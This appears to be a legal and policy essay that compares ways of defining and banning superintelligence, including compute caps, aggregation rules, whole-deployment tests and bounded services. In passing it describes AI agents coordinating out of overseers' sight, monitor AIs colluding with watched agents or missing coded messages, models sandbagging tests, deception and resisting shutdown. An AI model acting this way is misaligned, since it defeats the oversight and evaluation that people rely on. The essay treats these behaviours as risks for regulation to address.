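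The choice between "match" and "exceed" would matter less for many real models, because their abilities are so uneven. By the time a model equals skilled people at its weakest tasks, it will probably have overtaken them at many others. The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. A model may exceed the average adult at law, medicine and programming long before it exceeds the average lawyer, doctor or programmer, and neither "match" nor "exceed" specifies which group the law means.

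Another difficulty is that "performance" could include speed. A model that writes an ordinary report as well as a person, but 50 times faster, arguably exceeds human performance at writing reports. If a court accepted this, the first definition would cover the speed case. It would also cover much existing AI, since even the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol generates tokens about five times faster than a person thinks.

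### A line at human level and a line above it

The height of the line matters more for the speed and collective forms than it may seem to. Let *a* be the ability of one copy, with 1 standing for a skilled person, and let *L* be the legal limit. (Real ability is not a single number, but the simplification does no harm here.) A law that tests each model prohibits it if

*a* ≥ *L*.

This test does not depend on the number of copies or their speed. If *L* is 1, the law prohibits a human-level model and so every workforce built from it, whether the copies are fast or slow, separate or coordinated. If *L* is 1.5, the law covers only quality superintelligence, so it permits the human-level model, even as 10,000 fast copies or 500,000 coordinated agents.

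A limit at human level therefore stops speed and collective superintelligence by banning the human-level models they are built from, but a limit well above human level, applied to each model separately, allows both. Raising the limit also permits large numbers of more capable models, because a company can copy any model the law allows. With *L* at 1.5, it could lawfully run half a million copies of a model just below 1.5.

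The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 sets one of the highest capability thresholds, describing superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In this public appeal, the Future of Life Institute and many signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

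No copy of a human-level model comes close to meeting that standard. Even a quality superintelligence could fall short if it designed weapons better than anyone alive but wrote ordinary novels and judged character poorly. These faults are not serious in a public appeal, which is meant to get people to agree on an aim, but they would be if a legislature copied the sentence into a criminal law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set their threshold near human level but added other conditions. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), their bill describes superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and modify itself in ways that might escape human control. The last condition matters a lot for the speed and collective cases, because a company could copy a human-level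 model half a million times without meeting the definition if the model's weights were fixed and it had no means of changing them.

Their bill would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, but it would not ban superintelligence. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A narrow definition does less damage here than in a ban, since the evaluators could still notice other dangers.

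A limit at human level (*L* = 1) also leaves a gap, because it permits any model below that level. A network of specialists, each with an ability of 0.6, could therefore become a superintelligence without including a prohibited model.

### Whether the American bill bans today's AI

A low capability threshold would ban more than superintelligence. According to Congress.wiki, S. 2604, a defence bill, defines artificial *general* intelligence as systems that could "match or exceed human intelligence" across most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar described superintelligence in nearly the same words. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that on the day they announced their bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the description of superintelligence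 in the summary of their bill already fit a product on sale.

The change to "exceeds" weakens that complaint, but the bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is hacking into computers, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sponsors' announcement gave resisting shutdown as an example of a dangerous ability the law would prohibit.

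The bill covers the speed and collective forms mainly through this list. Some people are skilled at AI research, hacking or deception, so a human-level system would almost certainly have at least one of the listed traits. The bill would then prohibit the model itself, regardless of the number of copies.

Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, objects that the same list outlaws the AI that leading laboratories develop today. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one, including internally. Schlangen quotes the sponsors' press release, which stated that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, current models have two of the six precursor characteristics.

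The bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Casar has called for a ban on recursive self-improvement and pointed to this bill when asked how such a ban would work, but the bill uses the phrase only once and doesn't define it.

Schlangen's argument is strong, but a court need not follow a press release when it interprets a statute. It could read "automate" as doing the whole job. By Anthropic's account, none of Claude's research in August 2026 was fully autonomous, so its models might be allowed under that reading. The company would have more trouble with "greatly accelerate". METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, and many jurors would call that a great acceleration.

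The bill's structure gives some support to a narrower reading. Besides its permanent bans, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Stan reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

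If nearly every advanced model already had a prohibited trait, the department would have little left to license, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The sponsors could answer that the department would first supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, after which a model could return to the market. That might work for the ability to resist shutdown, but it seems much less practical for AI research, because a model that is good at programming and mathematics will be useful to AI researchers whether or not its developer intends it.

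Sanders and Casar appear to intend their bill to cover today's leading models. They argue that companies are already losing control of these models, and Sanders compares the industry to a car racing towards a cliff, whose driver should brake hard. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. Their position is coherent if a model that can hack, deceive and do AI research is dangerous enough to ban in its own right. But this is an argument for banning some existing AI, and supporters should say so openly, because voters who hear "superintelligence" will probably imagine something else.

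Others share the sponsors' fears but disagree with their remedy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote on the day of the announcement that he sees a case for a temporary pause and has long wanted an AI agency, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

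### Singular, plural and the legal unit

A legislature that wants to keep human-level AI lawful has to look for the danger in combinations of systems, so it matters whether a definition refers to one system or several. The first definition in the sponsors' summary concerns "an" AI system, while the second concerns "AI systems". Read literally, the second definition would cover half a million agents that could overthrow a government only by acting together, but the first would not. Press accounts of the introduced bill describe "a system" under both definitions, but reporters often simplify, so their wording is weak evidence of whether the bill uses the plural.

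Under US federal law, unless the context indicates otherwise, "words importing the singular include and apply to several persons, parties, or things", and plural words include the singular (1 U.S.C. § 1). Britain's Interpretation Act 1978 contains a similar rule. These rules seem at first to solve the problem by letting "a system" include several systems.

They do not, because applying a law to several things is different from adding those things together. Imagine a law that requires a licence for keeping "a dog that weighs over 40 kilograms". Under the rule, someone who keeps three dogs of 50 kilograms needs a licence for all three and cannot object that the law mentions only one dog. But someone who keeps three dogs of 20 kilograms needs no licence, even though the dogs weigh 60 kilograms together.

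The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021). Immigration law required the government to serve "a notice" containing certain information, but the government had spread it over more than one document. The court held that the law required a single document, and that the rule about singular and plural did not change this.

Writing the plural "systems" in the statute would help only a little. "Dogs that weigh over 40 kilograms" still usually means dogs that each weigh that much. "AI systems that have sufficient capabilities to overthrow a government" is more ambiguous, because people often speak of the capabilities of a group, such as an army. In a criminal case that ambiguity would favour the company, because courts in both countries tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in favour of the defendant. The penalties here run to 20 years in prison in America and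 life in Britain.

The main trouble is that "system" has several reasonable meanings, which give very different counts:

| What counts as one system | Systems in the speed case | Systems in the collective case |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 1 | 1 |
| Each running copy | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| All copies that work on a shared task | 10,000 | 1 |
| Everything one company runs | 1 | 1 |

Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and what they can do depends on how many copies run and with what tools, so treating the weights alone as the system leaves out part of what determines its capabilities. An evaluator who tested "the model" would probably test one copy, and so would be using the second meaning in practice. The last meaning is too broad, because it would treat a million unrelated conversations with a chatbot as a single mind.

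The third meaning matches the difference between speed and collective superintelligence. It would let a prosecutor treat the 500,000 coordinated agents as one system, but a company could try to avoid it by splitting a project into tasks that looked separate on paper. It also does not address the speed case.

The sponsors' summary might cover the speed case anyway, because it includes a system that "can easily be modified" to have the prohibited capabilities. Turning separate copies into a team takes only some orchestration software, which is surely an easy modification for a company that already runs thousands of them. The company could reply that adding software around a model does not modify the model, and that buying more chips to run more copies modifies nothing.

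The sponsors plainly worry about groups of agents. Their announcement quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other in July, including "We should obey collective". But no single agent in that incident had to be especially intelligent, and the first definition in the summary tests one system at a time.

### Agents that belong to different owners

In the cases so far, the obvious defendant is the company that runs all the copies. Now suppose that each of the 500,000 agents belongs to a different person or business, that the agents hire one another through an online market, and that no owner knows what the whole network can do.

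Even a very wide definition of "system" would not be enough here. Section 2 of the British draft refers to a system's "developers", but nobody developed the market's combined behaviour. Section 9 applies only if somebody intentionally deploys or operates the superintelligence, but each owner operates only a tiny part of it. If one owner withdrew, 499,999 agents would remain and the network would be about as dangerous as before, so it would be hard to show that any one owner had made a difference.

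The draft allows a court to convict people who take part in somebody else's offence, but only if there is an offence. It also gives individuals a defence if they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Most owners would have a good claim to the first two. The law would also apply only if a substantial part of the activity took place in the United Kingdom, and the agents could be anywhere.

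A ban on components works much better against such a network. If every agent matches a skilled person, or has one of the six precursor traits, every owner breaks the American law separately, and prosecutors don't have to prove anything about the network. The government could act against the few companies that supplied the model instead of prosecuting half a million people. But the ban would not cover a network of specialist agents that are each lawful.

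The suppliers may also be the best target under a wider definition. If most of the agents run on one company's servers, that company could be said to operate the network even though its customers own the agents. It would at least have the records needed to see how the agents interact. But a supplier might not know what its customers' agents were doing together, and the British draft's requirement of intention would then be an obstacle again. A network spread across many suppliers and privately owned computers would lack even this point of control.

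### The test cases under each definition

The table below applies the definitions to the three test cases and to the network of separately owned agents. It assumes that the human-level model is about as good as skilled people at most kinds of work, and that the quality system is better than people across many subjects.

| Text | Speed case | Collective case | Quality case | Agents with different owners |
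|---|---|---|---|---|
| British draft, section 3 | Probably not, unless the copies count together | Yes, if the team is one system and could defeat the authorities | Yes, if it could defeat the authorities | Doubtful, with no clear operator |
| American summary, "match or exceed" | Yes, each copy | Yes, each agent | Yes | Yes, each agent |
| American bill as reported, "exceeds" | Only if speed counts as performance | Only if the team is one system | Yes | Probably not |
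| American bill, power to disempower humanity | Probably not, unless the copies count together | Yes, if the team is one system and powerful enough | Yes, if powerful enough | Doubtful, with no clear operator |
| American bill, precursor characteristics | Yes, each copy | Yes, each agent | Yes, if it has a listed trait | Yes, each agent with a listed trait |
| 2025 Statement | Probably not | Only if the team is one system and outperforms everyone | Yes, if its lead is large and broad enough | Probably not |
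| Hawley–Blumenthal definition | Only if the model can modify itself | Only if the model or team can modify itself | Only if it can modify itself | Only agents that can modify themselves |

The British ban on automated research would apply to any of these cases if the owner used the systems for AI research without human approval at each stage, but not if the owner used them for medicine or logistics. The American pause depends on training compute. The human-level model in the test cases took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵, so the pause would stop companies from developing such a model until the new department had written its rules.

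Only two definitions in the table have an unqualified "yes" for both the speed and the collective case, and those two prohibit the human-level model itself. The definitions that would allow that model cover the collective only if a court counts the whole team as one system.

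## Drafting a ban that reaches all three forms

A legislature that wants to ban all three forms without prohibiting human-level models has to regulate how people run those models, by limiting how much computation they use, how many copies run or what the copies do together.

### Caps on running computation

One option is to cap how much computation a system may use per second. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, has proposed such a cap alongside one on training. *Close the Gates* (2023) argued for hard limits in general terms. The expanded version, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposes starting with limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computation that goes into any AI output, including the model's training, and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate at which any system runs.

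About 100,000 H100 chips can perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s. How many human-speed copies they can run depends on how much computation each copy needs, and estimates of that vary widely. Aguirre suggests 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching a human brain's abilities. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed.

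| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s per copy | Copies under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's upper figure | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 |
| Aguirre's calculation for GPT-4 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 33,000 |
| Carlsmith's figure for a brain | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 |
| Aguirre's figure for Llama 3.1 405B | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 330,000 |
| One gaming PC | About 10¹⁴ | 1 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B by the 2*P* rule, at 7 tokens per second | 6 × 10¹² | 18 million |

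Aguirre's figures look too high for language models. The GPT-4 calculation uses a leaked estimate of 560 trillion FLOP per token. By the 2*P* rule, a model needing that much compute would have 280 trillion active parameters, over a hundred times more than any model of known size. The intended figure was probably 560 billion, which would raise the number of copies from 33,000 to about 25 million. Chips achieve perhaps 5% to 30% of their rated speed in practice, so if the law counted rated speed, the 18 million copies in the last row would fall to between 1 and 5 million.

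Hard problems can take far more computation. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each of a set of puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. Solving them as fast as people do would take about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the cap would allow only one copy running at that speed.

Aguirre's rule for adding computation together is more original than the figures. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* start with a single output and count every earlier computation that could have changed it, tracing back until they reach a point where a person significantly changed the input. Half a million agents that use each other's results therefore count as one system, even if each has a different owner.

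The cap does not add together the computation of copies that work separately, so it misses the speed case. Even at Aguirre's highest estimate, each of the 10,000 copies running at 50 times human speed would use 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 1/200 of the cap. The cap stops the collective case only if each agent needs more than 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It would probably not have stopped OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team, which generated about 410,000 tokens per second. Even if the model had a trillion active parameters, generating those tokens would take only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than 1% of the cap, excluding the computation needed to read inputs.

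The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on each output may restrain large teams more. A team running at the full 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach it in 116 days. But a company could restart the count by having an employee substantially rewrite the agents' instructions every few months. The tracing rule could also catch harmless activity. If an assistant summarised a web page that another AI had written, a literal reading of the rule would count the computation behind the page, including that AI's training, against the assistant.

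A lower cap would stop more collectives but would be harder to enforce. To block 500,000 copies of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the cap would have to be below about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of actual arithmetic, which about 9,500 H100s could do at 30% of their rated speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more but may miss smaller ones. Inspectors can shut down a known site of any size, but the paper argues that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as limits get lower.

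Like a training threshold, the cap would weaken as algorithms improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations developers could have made under various limits on computation, and concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the computation needed per copy fell 2.5-fold each year, a rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, the cap would allow about ten times as many copies after two and a half years. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap in response.

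A law could cover the speed case by limiting how fast each copy runs. Aguirre mentions a hardware speed limit that a regulator could set. Such a limit would reduce the copies in the speed case to the equivalent of 10,000 ordinary workers, but the company could make up the lost output by running more copies. It would also slow harmless services, such as voice assistants and programming tools, whose users just want quick responses.

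### Counting copies and agents as one system

A legislature could instead write an aggregation rule into its definition of "AI system", such as a rule that all copies and agents under one person's control are a single system. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this kind of provision an extending definition because it expressly adds things that a term's ordinary meaning may leave out. The rule would not ban anything by itself, but it would determine what a court measures against the limit.

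Competition law has long had a similar rule. European law applies to an "undertaking", which can consist of several companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) concerned a Spanish firm that had bought two trucks from a Daimler subsidiary. The European Commission later found that Daimler had colluded with other truck makers on prices, and the firm sued the subsidiary for about €22,000. The court held that the subsidiary could be liable if it formed one economic unit with its parent and its business was connected with the cartel.

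In these cases, the courts look at who actually makes the decisions. Cauffman (2022), in *Case C-882/19 Sumal SL v. Mercedes Benz Trucks España SL*, explains that a subsidiary belongs to its parent's undertaking if it carries out the parent's instructions "in all material respects". So an AI company could not escape a similar rule by dividing 500,000 agents among 500 subsidiaries. The European court also treats "undertaking" as a functional concept, whose boundaries depend on the conduct in question. A court could similarly treat a company's agents as one system when they attack a network together and as separate systems when they answer customers' questions.

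American money-laundering law shows how a numerical threshold can apply to combined amounts. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer cannot avoid the report by splitting a deposit. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) describes someone who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and $6,000 into an employer's account on the same day. A bank that knows about both deposits must report them.

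FinCEN, the agency that enforces these rules, presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can conclude otherwise if, for example, the businesses share staff and premises or keep paying each other's bills. For AI agents, the equivalent signs might be a shared memory, a common budget or a lead agent that assigns their work.

The bank's duty depends on what it learns in the ordinary course of business. A similar rule for AI would have to require companies to keep logs, since a company without them could truthfully say it knew nothing.

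Drafters would also have to decide whose copies to add together. Counting every copy a company runs would cover the speed case, but it would also treat a popular chatbot's unrelated conversations as one system. Counting copies by the person they work for, as the cash rules do, would avoid this but miss 10,000 fast copies working for 10,000 customers. One compromise would be to count all of a company's copies but apply the total only to tests of dangerous effects, so that many harmless conversations would not be an offence.

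Futures markets have a rule that comes closer to the speed case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* (2018) caps how many contracts a trader may hold in commodities such as wheat. It combines the accounts that a person controls or has a stake of 10% or more in, with exemptions for businesses that trade independently. But someone who holds or controls accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must combine them despite those exemptions. Copies with the same weights and similar instructions are much like such accounts.

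That rule evidently went too far. The National Law Review reports that the regulator gave traders relief from it unless they deliberately used the accounts to evade the limits. An AI rule that counted all copies of a model together would probably meet the same objection, since thousands of unrelated businesses may use one model.

### When the agents have many owners

A test based on common control fails when every agent has a different owner. In a market where 500,000 people each own one agent, regulators applying the test would count 500,000 small systems, even if the agents together could overwhelm a government.

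The futures rules offer a partial answer, because they treat people who act under an "expressed or implied agreement or understanding" as one trader. A similar rule in the ban could catch owners who conspire. Agents that hire one another also have agreements, but so do a baker and a miller, who run separate businesses. A law that merged everyone who traded would treat the whole economy as one system, while a law that required a shared aim would miss a market whose members each pursue their own aims.

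Another cash case suggests regulating the intermediary. A customer gave $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company, to send to the same person. According to FinCEN, neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, so it had to file a report, as Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism & Financial Institutions* explains. In a market of AI agents, the model supplier, the cloud provider or the marketplace might be in the same position. A law could require them to look for large groups of cooperating agents and to interrupt any that became dangerous.

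This works best if a few companies host most of the agents. If agents were spread evenly over 50 platforms and contacted each other at random, each platform would see only about 4% of the messages. Platforms would then have to share data, which would expose a lot of private business.

Aguirre's tracing rule avoids the problem of ownership, but it needs a minimum degree of connection so that exchanging a single message doesn't make two agents count as one system. For example, a law could count agents as one system if they repeatedly use each other's results to pursue a task none of them could finish alone. That would cover a market that had become a collective, though it would still be hard to say which owner should go to prison. Ordering platforms to disconnect the agents seems more practical than prosecuting an owner.

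### Testing the whole deployment

Once a law has defined the system, it can ban systems that can produce certain effects, such as disabling a country's armed forces. The evaluator then has to test the copies together, with the tools, memory and orchestration they will have when deployed. Testing one copy is not enough, because Kim and colleagues found that working in a team can greatly improve or worsen results.

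Small tests can be badly misleading. Suppose each agent has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of finding a way into a secure network, and one success is enough for the whole team:

| Agents working on the problem | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 500,000 | Practically 100% |

An evaluator who tested a team of 100 agents 20 times would see no successes about 82% of the time. This example leaves out cooperation, which could make the larger team even more dangerous. Evaluators should test several team sizes and measure how quickly results improve as teams grow. The law should require a new test whenever a company greatly increases the number of agents or changes how they work together.

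An evaluator must also check whether supposedly separate copies can find one another. OpenAI's agents found one another in July 2026, and a test that kept them apart would have missed it. Testing the full population reduces such errors, but it can be very expensive, and it means running the system that the law is meant to prevent. That test needs an isolated network and a limit on how far the evaluators will go.

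*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that evaluations are unsuitable as the main trigger for a pause because they cannot cover every risk. It argues for limits on computation instead, because these are more objective and let governments act earlier. This is a good argument against relying on effect tests alone, but a computation limit also misses some risks, such as those from better algorithms. It would be sensible to require anyone above a set level of computation to undergo an effect test, and to use the results to decide what they may run.

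An effect test can reach all three forms while leaving harmless systems alone, even very large ones, but the remedy may be less precise. ControlAI's British draft would require a court that convicted someone of building or running a superintelligence to order the forfeiture of the relevant weights, software and hardware, and normally their destruction. That makes sense for a dangerous quality system. In a collective, the danger may come from how the AIs are organized, while thousands of customers use the same weights for lawful work. A court should be able to order the collective broken up instead.

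### Limits on autonomy, numbers and communication

Another approach is to restrict the autonomy that makes a population of agents powerful. Aguirre's plan sorts AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and applies the strictest licensing to those strong in all three. Developers of those systems would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

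A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can carry out long or complex tasks without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. The second condition is needed because adding tools to a chatbot is easy. But Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. A limit on autonomy could therefore become a ban on the most capable models.

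A legislature could instead require people to approve what the systems do, which would restrain all three forms but require a great many reviewers. Suppose each copy needs approval after every eight hours' worth of human work, and each approval takes five minutes. Both the speed case and the collective case complete 500,000 hours of human work every hour, so the company would need more than 5,000 reviewers on duty at all times. A copy at 50 times human speed would finish its eight hours' worth in under ten minutes and then wait five more, which would reduce its effective speed to 33 times that of a human. Tired reviewers might approve nearly everything, and a reviewer could approve a dangerous idea from a quality superintelligence without understanding it.

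Limiting the number of agents is simpler but easier to get around. If the law allowed 1,000 agents per project, a company could run each at 75 times human speed and get as much work done as 75,000 agents at human speed. It could also have one agent play several roles in turn. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the number of agents multiplied by their speed, which amounts to a cap on the computation used to run them. The limit would also stop large teams of agents from doing harmless work such as checking mathematical proofs.

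Communication is a more natural target for a law against collectives, since separate copies cannot easily work as a team without it. Koopmanschap and Barten found that five of the eight proposals they reviewed would restrict the bandwidth or delay of connections between chips. Aguirre suggests hardware that lets chips connect only to approved chips. Such measures work far better against training than against agents, which can leave each other messages on any website.

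The law could require agents to communicate only in language people can read, over channels that keep a record. Aguirre gives human understanding priority even if machines could communicate more efficiently another way. But someone has to read the messages, and the Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million in 88 hours. At a minute per message, keeping up would have taken about 500 people reading continuously. In practice other AI systems would do most of the reading, and they might miss coded messages or cooperate with the agents they were watching. A strict limit on communication between agents would also hinder ordinary commerce, such as booking a room through an agent that deals with the hotel's agent.

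None of these limits on numbers or communication would restrain a single brilliant system.

### Banning the human-level component

A ban on human-level models avoids most of these difficulties, because a regulator tests one model and does not have to track half a million copies. If its definition is broad enough, the ban covers quality superintelligence as well as the other two forms.

For a related reason, Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, even though their main concern is superintelligence. Such automation could lead to rapid, uncontrollable gains. Aguirre adds that once a company has paid for a powerful system, it will face enormous pressure to use it, and someone may steal or leak it. If the system's weights have spread, a ban cannot recall every copy.

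Developers might avoid the ban by making a model underperform on tests, or by building a network of specialist systems that are each below human level. The larger problem is that the ban would probably prohibit much of the general-purpose AI that people already use, as the dispute over the American bill shows.

Aguirre thinks society would lose surprisingly little, because scientists with good tools could achieve most of what people want from superintelligence. He accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". Supporters of a component ban should acknowledge this cost too, especially to patients who may not live to see those cures.

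### Drexler's case for bounded services

A legislature might leave a network of specialists lawful on purpose. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler gave the best-known argument that such a network could provide the benefits of superintelligence. He objected that researchers usually imagine advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent. He preferred to look at how people build AI systems, through research and development, and at what those systems do, which is perform tasks or, in his term, provide services.

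*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) explains that each service delivers a bounded result for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might design a protein, another might predict its side effects and a third might plan the laboratory work. Each could be superhuman at its own job without having any aim beyond it. If a new task came up, other services would develop a service for it.

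Drexler argues that this ability to develop new services is itself general intelligence. The system as a whole can learn to do anything, but no single agent needs to have goals or plan for the distant future. People could still build agents, which Drexler describes as "a class of service-providing products" (quoted on the EA Forum), but progress does not depend on them. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, argues that people can steer superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

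Such a network could be a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Keeping it legal would preserve much of what people hope for from AI, including better medicines and faster science. People could inspect the results passing between services and replace a service that performed badly. Aguirre, who wants a much stricter ban than Drexler's argument implies, also favours composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI and humans oversee the whole. His tracing rule encourages this design because the count stops wherever a person makes a significant change.

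The argument has a serious difficulty on its own terms, because services can do AI research. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, expected that automating research and development would lead to "recursive technology improvement". Shah (2019), in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, infers that an intelligence explosion could happen before anyone built a single superintelligent agent. A law that permitted every kind of service would therefore permit a route to quality superintelligence, so any exemption would have to exclude services that build better AI.

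A government or company that controls obedient services could also use them against the public, for example to plan a coup, even if none of the services had aims of its own. Any exemption for services should therefore still depend on a test of the whole deployment's effects.

### Whether competition would join the services together

Many people doubt that services would stay separate. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by someone who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, considers the ideas important but doubts many of his conclusions. The most practical objection is that customers would pay more for agents. A customer using separate services has to decide what to ask for, check each result and pass it on. An agent that accepts a goal and does all of this saves them most of the work.

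Aguirre makes a similar point about employers, who will pay thousands of dollars a year for something that replaces a worker but not for a tool that makes the worker more productive. Speed also gives companies a reason to remove human approval. Suppose a service takes ten minutes to complete each of a project's 100 stages, and a person needs an hour to approve each result. The project takes about 117 hours with approvals and 17 without them. A company that removed the approvals could finish about seven times faster than rivals that kept them, and those rivals would feel pressure to do the same.

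Competitive pressure is a strong reason to expect agents in an unregulated market, but a weaker objection to a law. If every company has to keep its services separate, none gains a lawful advantage by combining them. Companies would still have an incentive to cheat or move abroad, which enforcement and a treaty would have to address.

Evidence from the agents of 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat team worked somewhat as Drexler imagined, since most of its agents proved small statements that software could check. Anthropic also found that agents cooperate best when they treat each other as tools. Evidently, not every member of a very large project needs broad aims.

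However, those agents were copies of a general model, and only their instructions and tools made them specialists. The same copy could have worked on a cyberattack instead. Agents have also prevailed in the market, and Anthropic already uses them in the AI research that an exemption would have to exclude.

The evidence therefore suggests that Drexler is right about what is possible and his critics are right about what companies will build without a law. An exemption for bounded services would have to define the bounds in terms an inspector could check. Each service could have a fixed task, a computation limit and a deadline. It could also be technically unable to start or contact other agents without approval, so that its limits did not depend on it obeying instructions. A rule requiring specialised models would be stricter, but it would exclude most of the systems that have produced the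 impressive results.

### The devices compared

The table shows what each device could reach if a government enforced it well. "Collective" includes agents with different owners unless otherwise noted.

| Device | Speed | Collective | Quality | Main cost to lawful activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a system's running computation | No, if copies work separately | Yes, above the cap | Only if it needs a lot of computation to run | Restricts long reasoning in science and medicine |
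| Speed limit on each copy | Yes, but the owner can run more copies | Slows it | Slows it | Slower programming tools and voice assistants |
| Aggregation by common control, with a capability limit | Yes, if the law counts everything a company runs | Yes, with one owner | No added reach | May merge unrelated chatbot conversations |
| Aggregation by cooperation, with a capability limit | No | Yes | No added reach | Monitoring of private messages and trade between agents |
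| Effect test on the whole deployment | Yes, if the test covers all the copies | Yes, if somebody can assemble the agents for testing | Yes, for effects that evaluators think to test | Delay and expensive tests |
| Human approval at each stage | Yes | Yes, if every owner complies | Partly, since reviewers may not understand its ideas | Thousands of reviewers and slower work |
| Limit on the number of agents | Partly, since fewer copies can run faster | Yes, with one owner | No | Stops large harmless projects |
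| Limit on communication between agents | No | Yes, if agents cannot find other channels | No | Hinders online trade and teamwork |
| Ban on human-level models | Yes | Yes, except networks of weaker specialists | Yes, if the definition is broad | Prohibits much general-purpose AI |
| Ban with an exemption for bounded services | Yes | Permits some collectives on purpose | Yes, if services cannot do AI research | Gives up autonomous agents and automated AI research |
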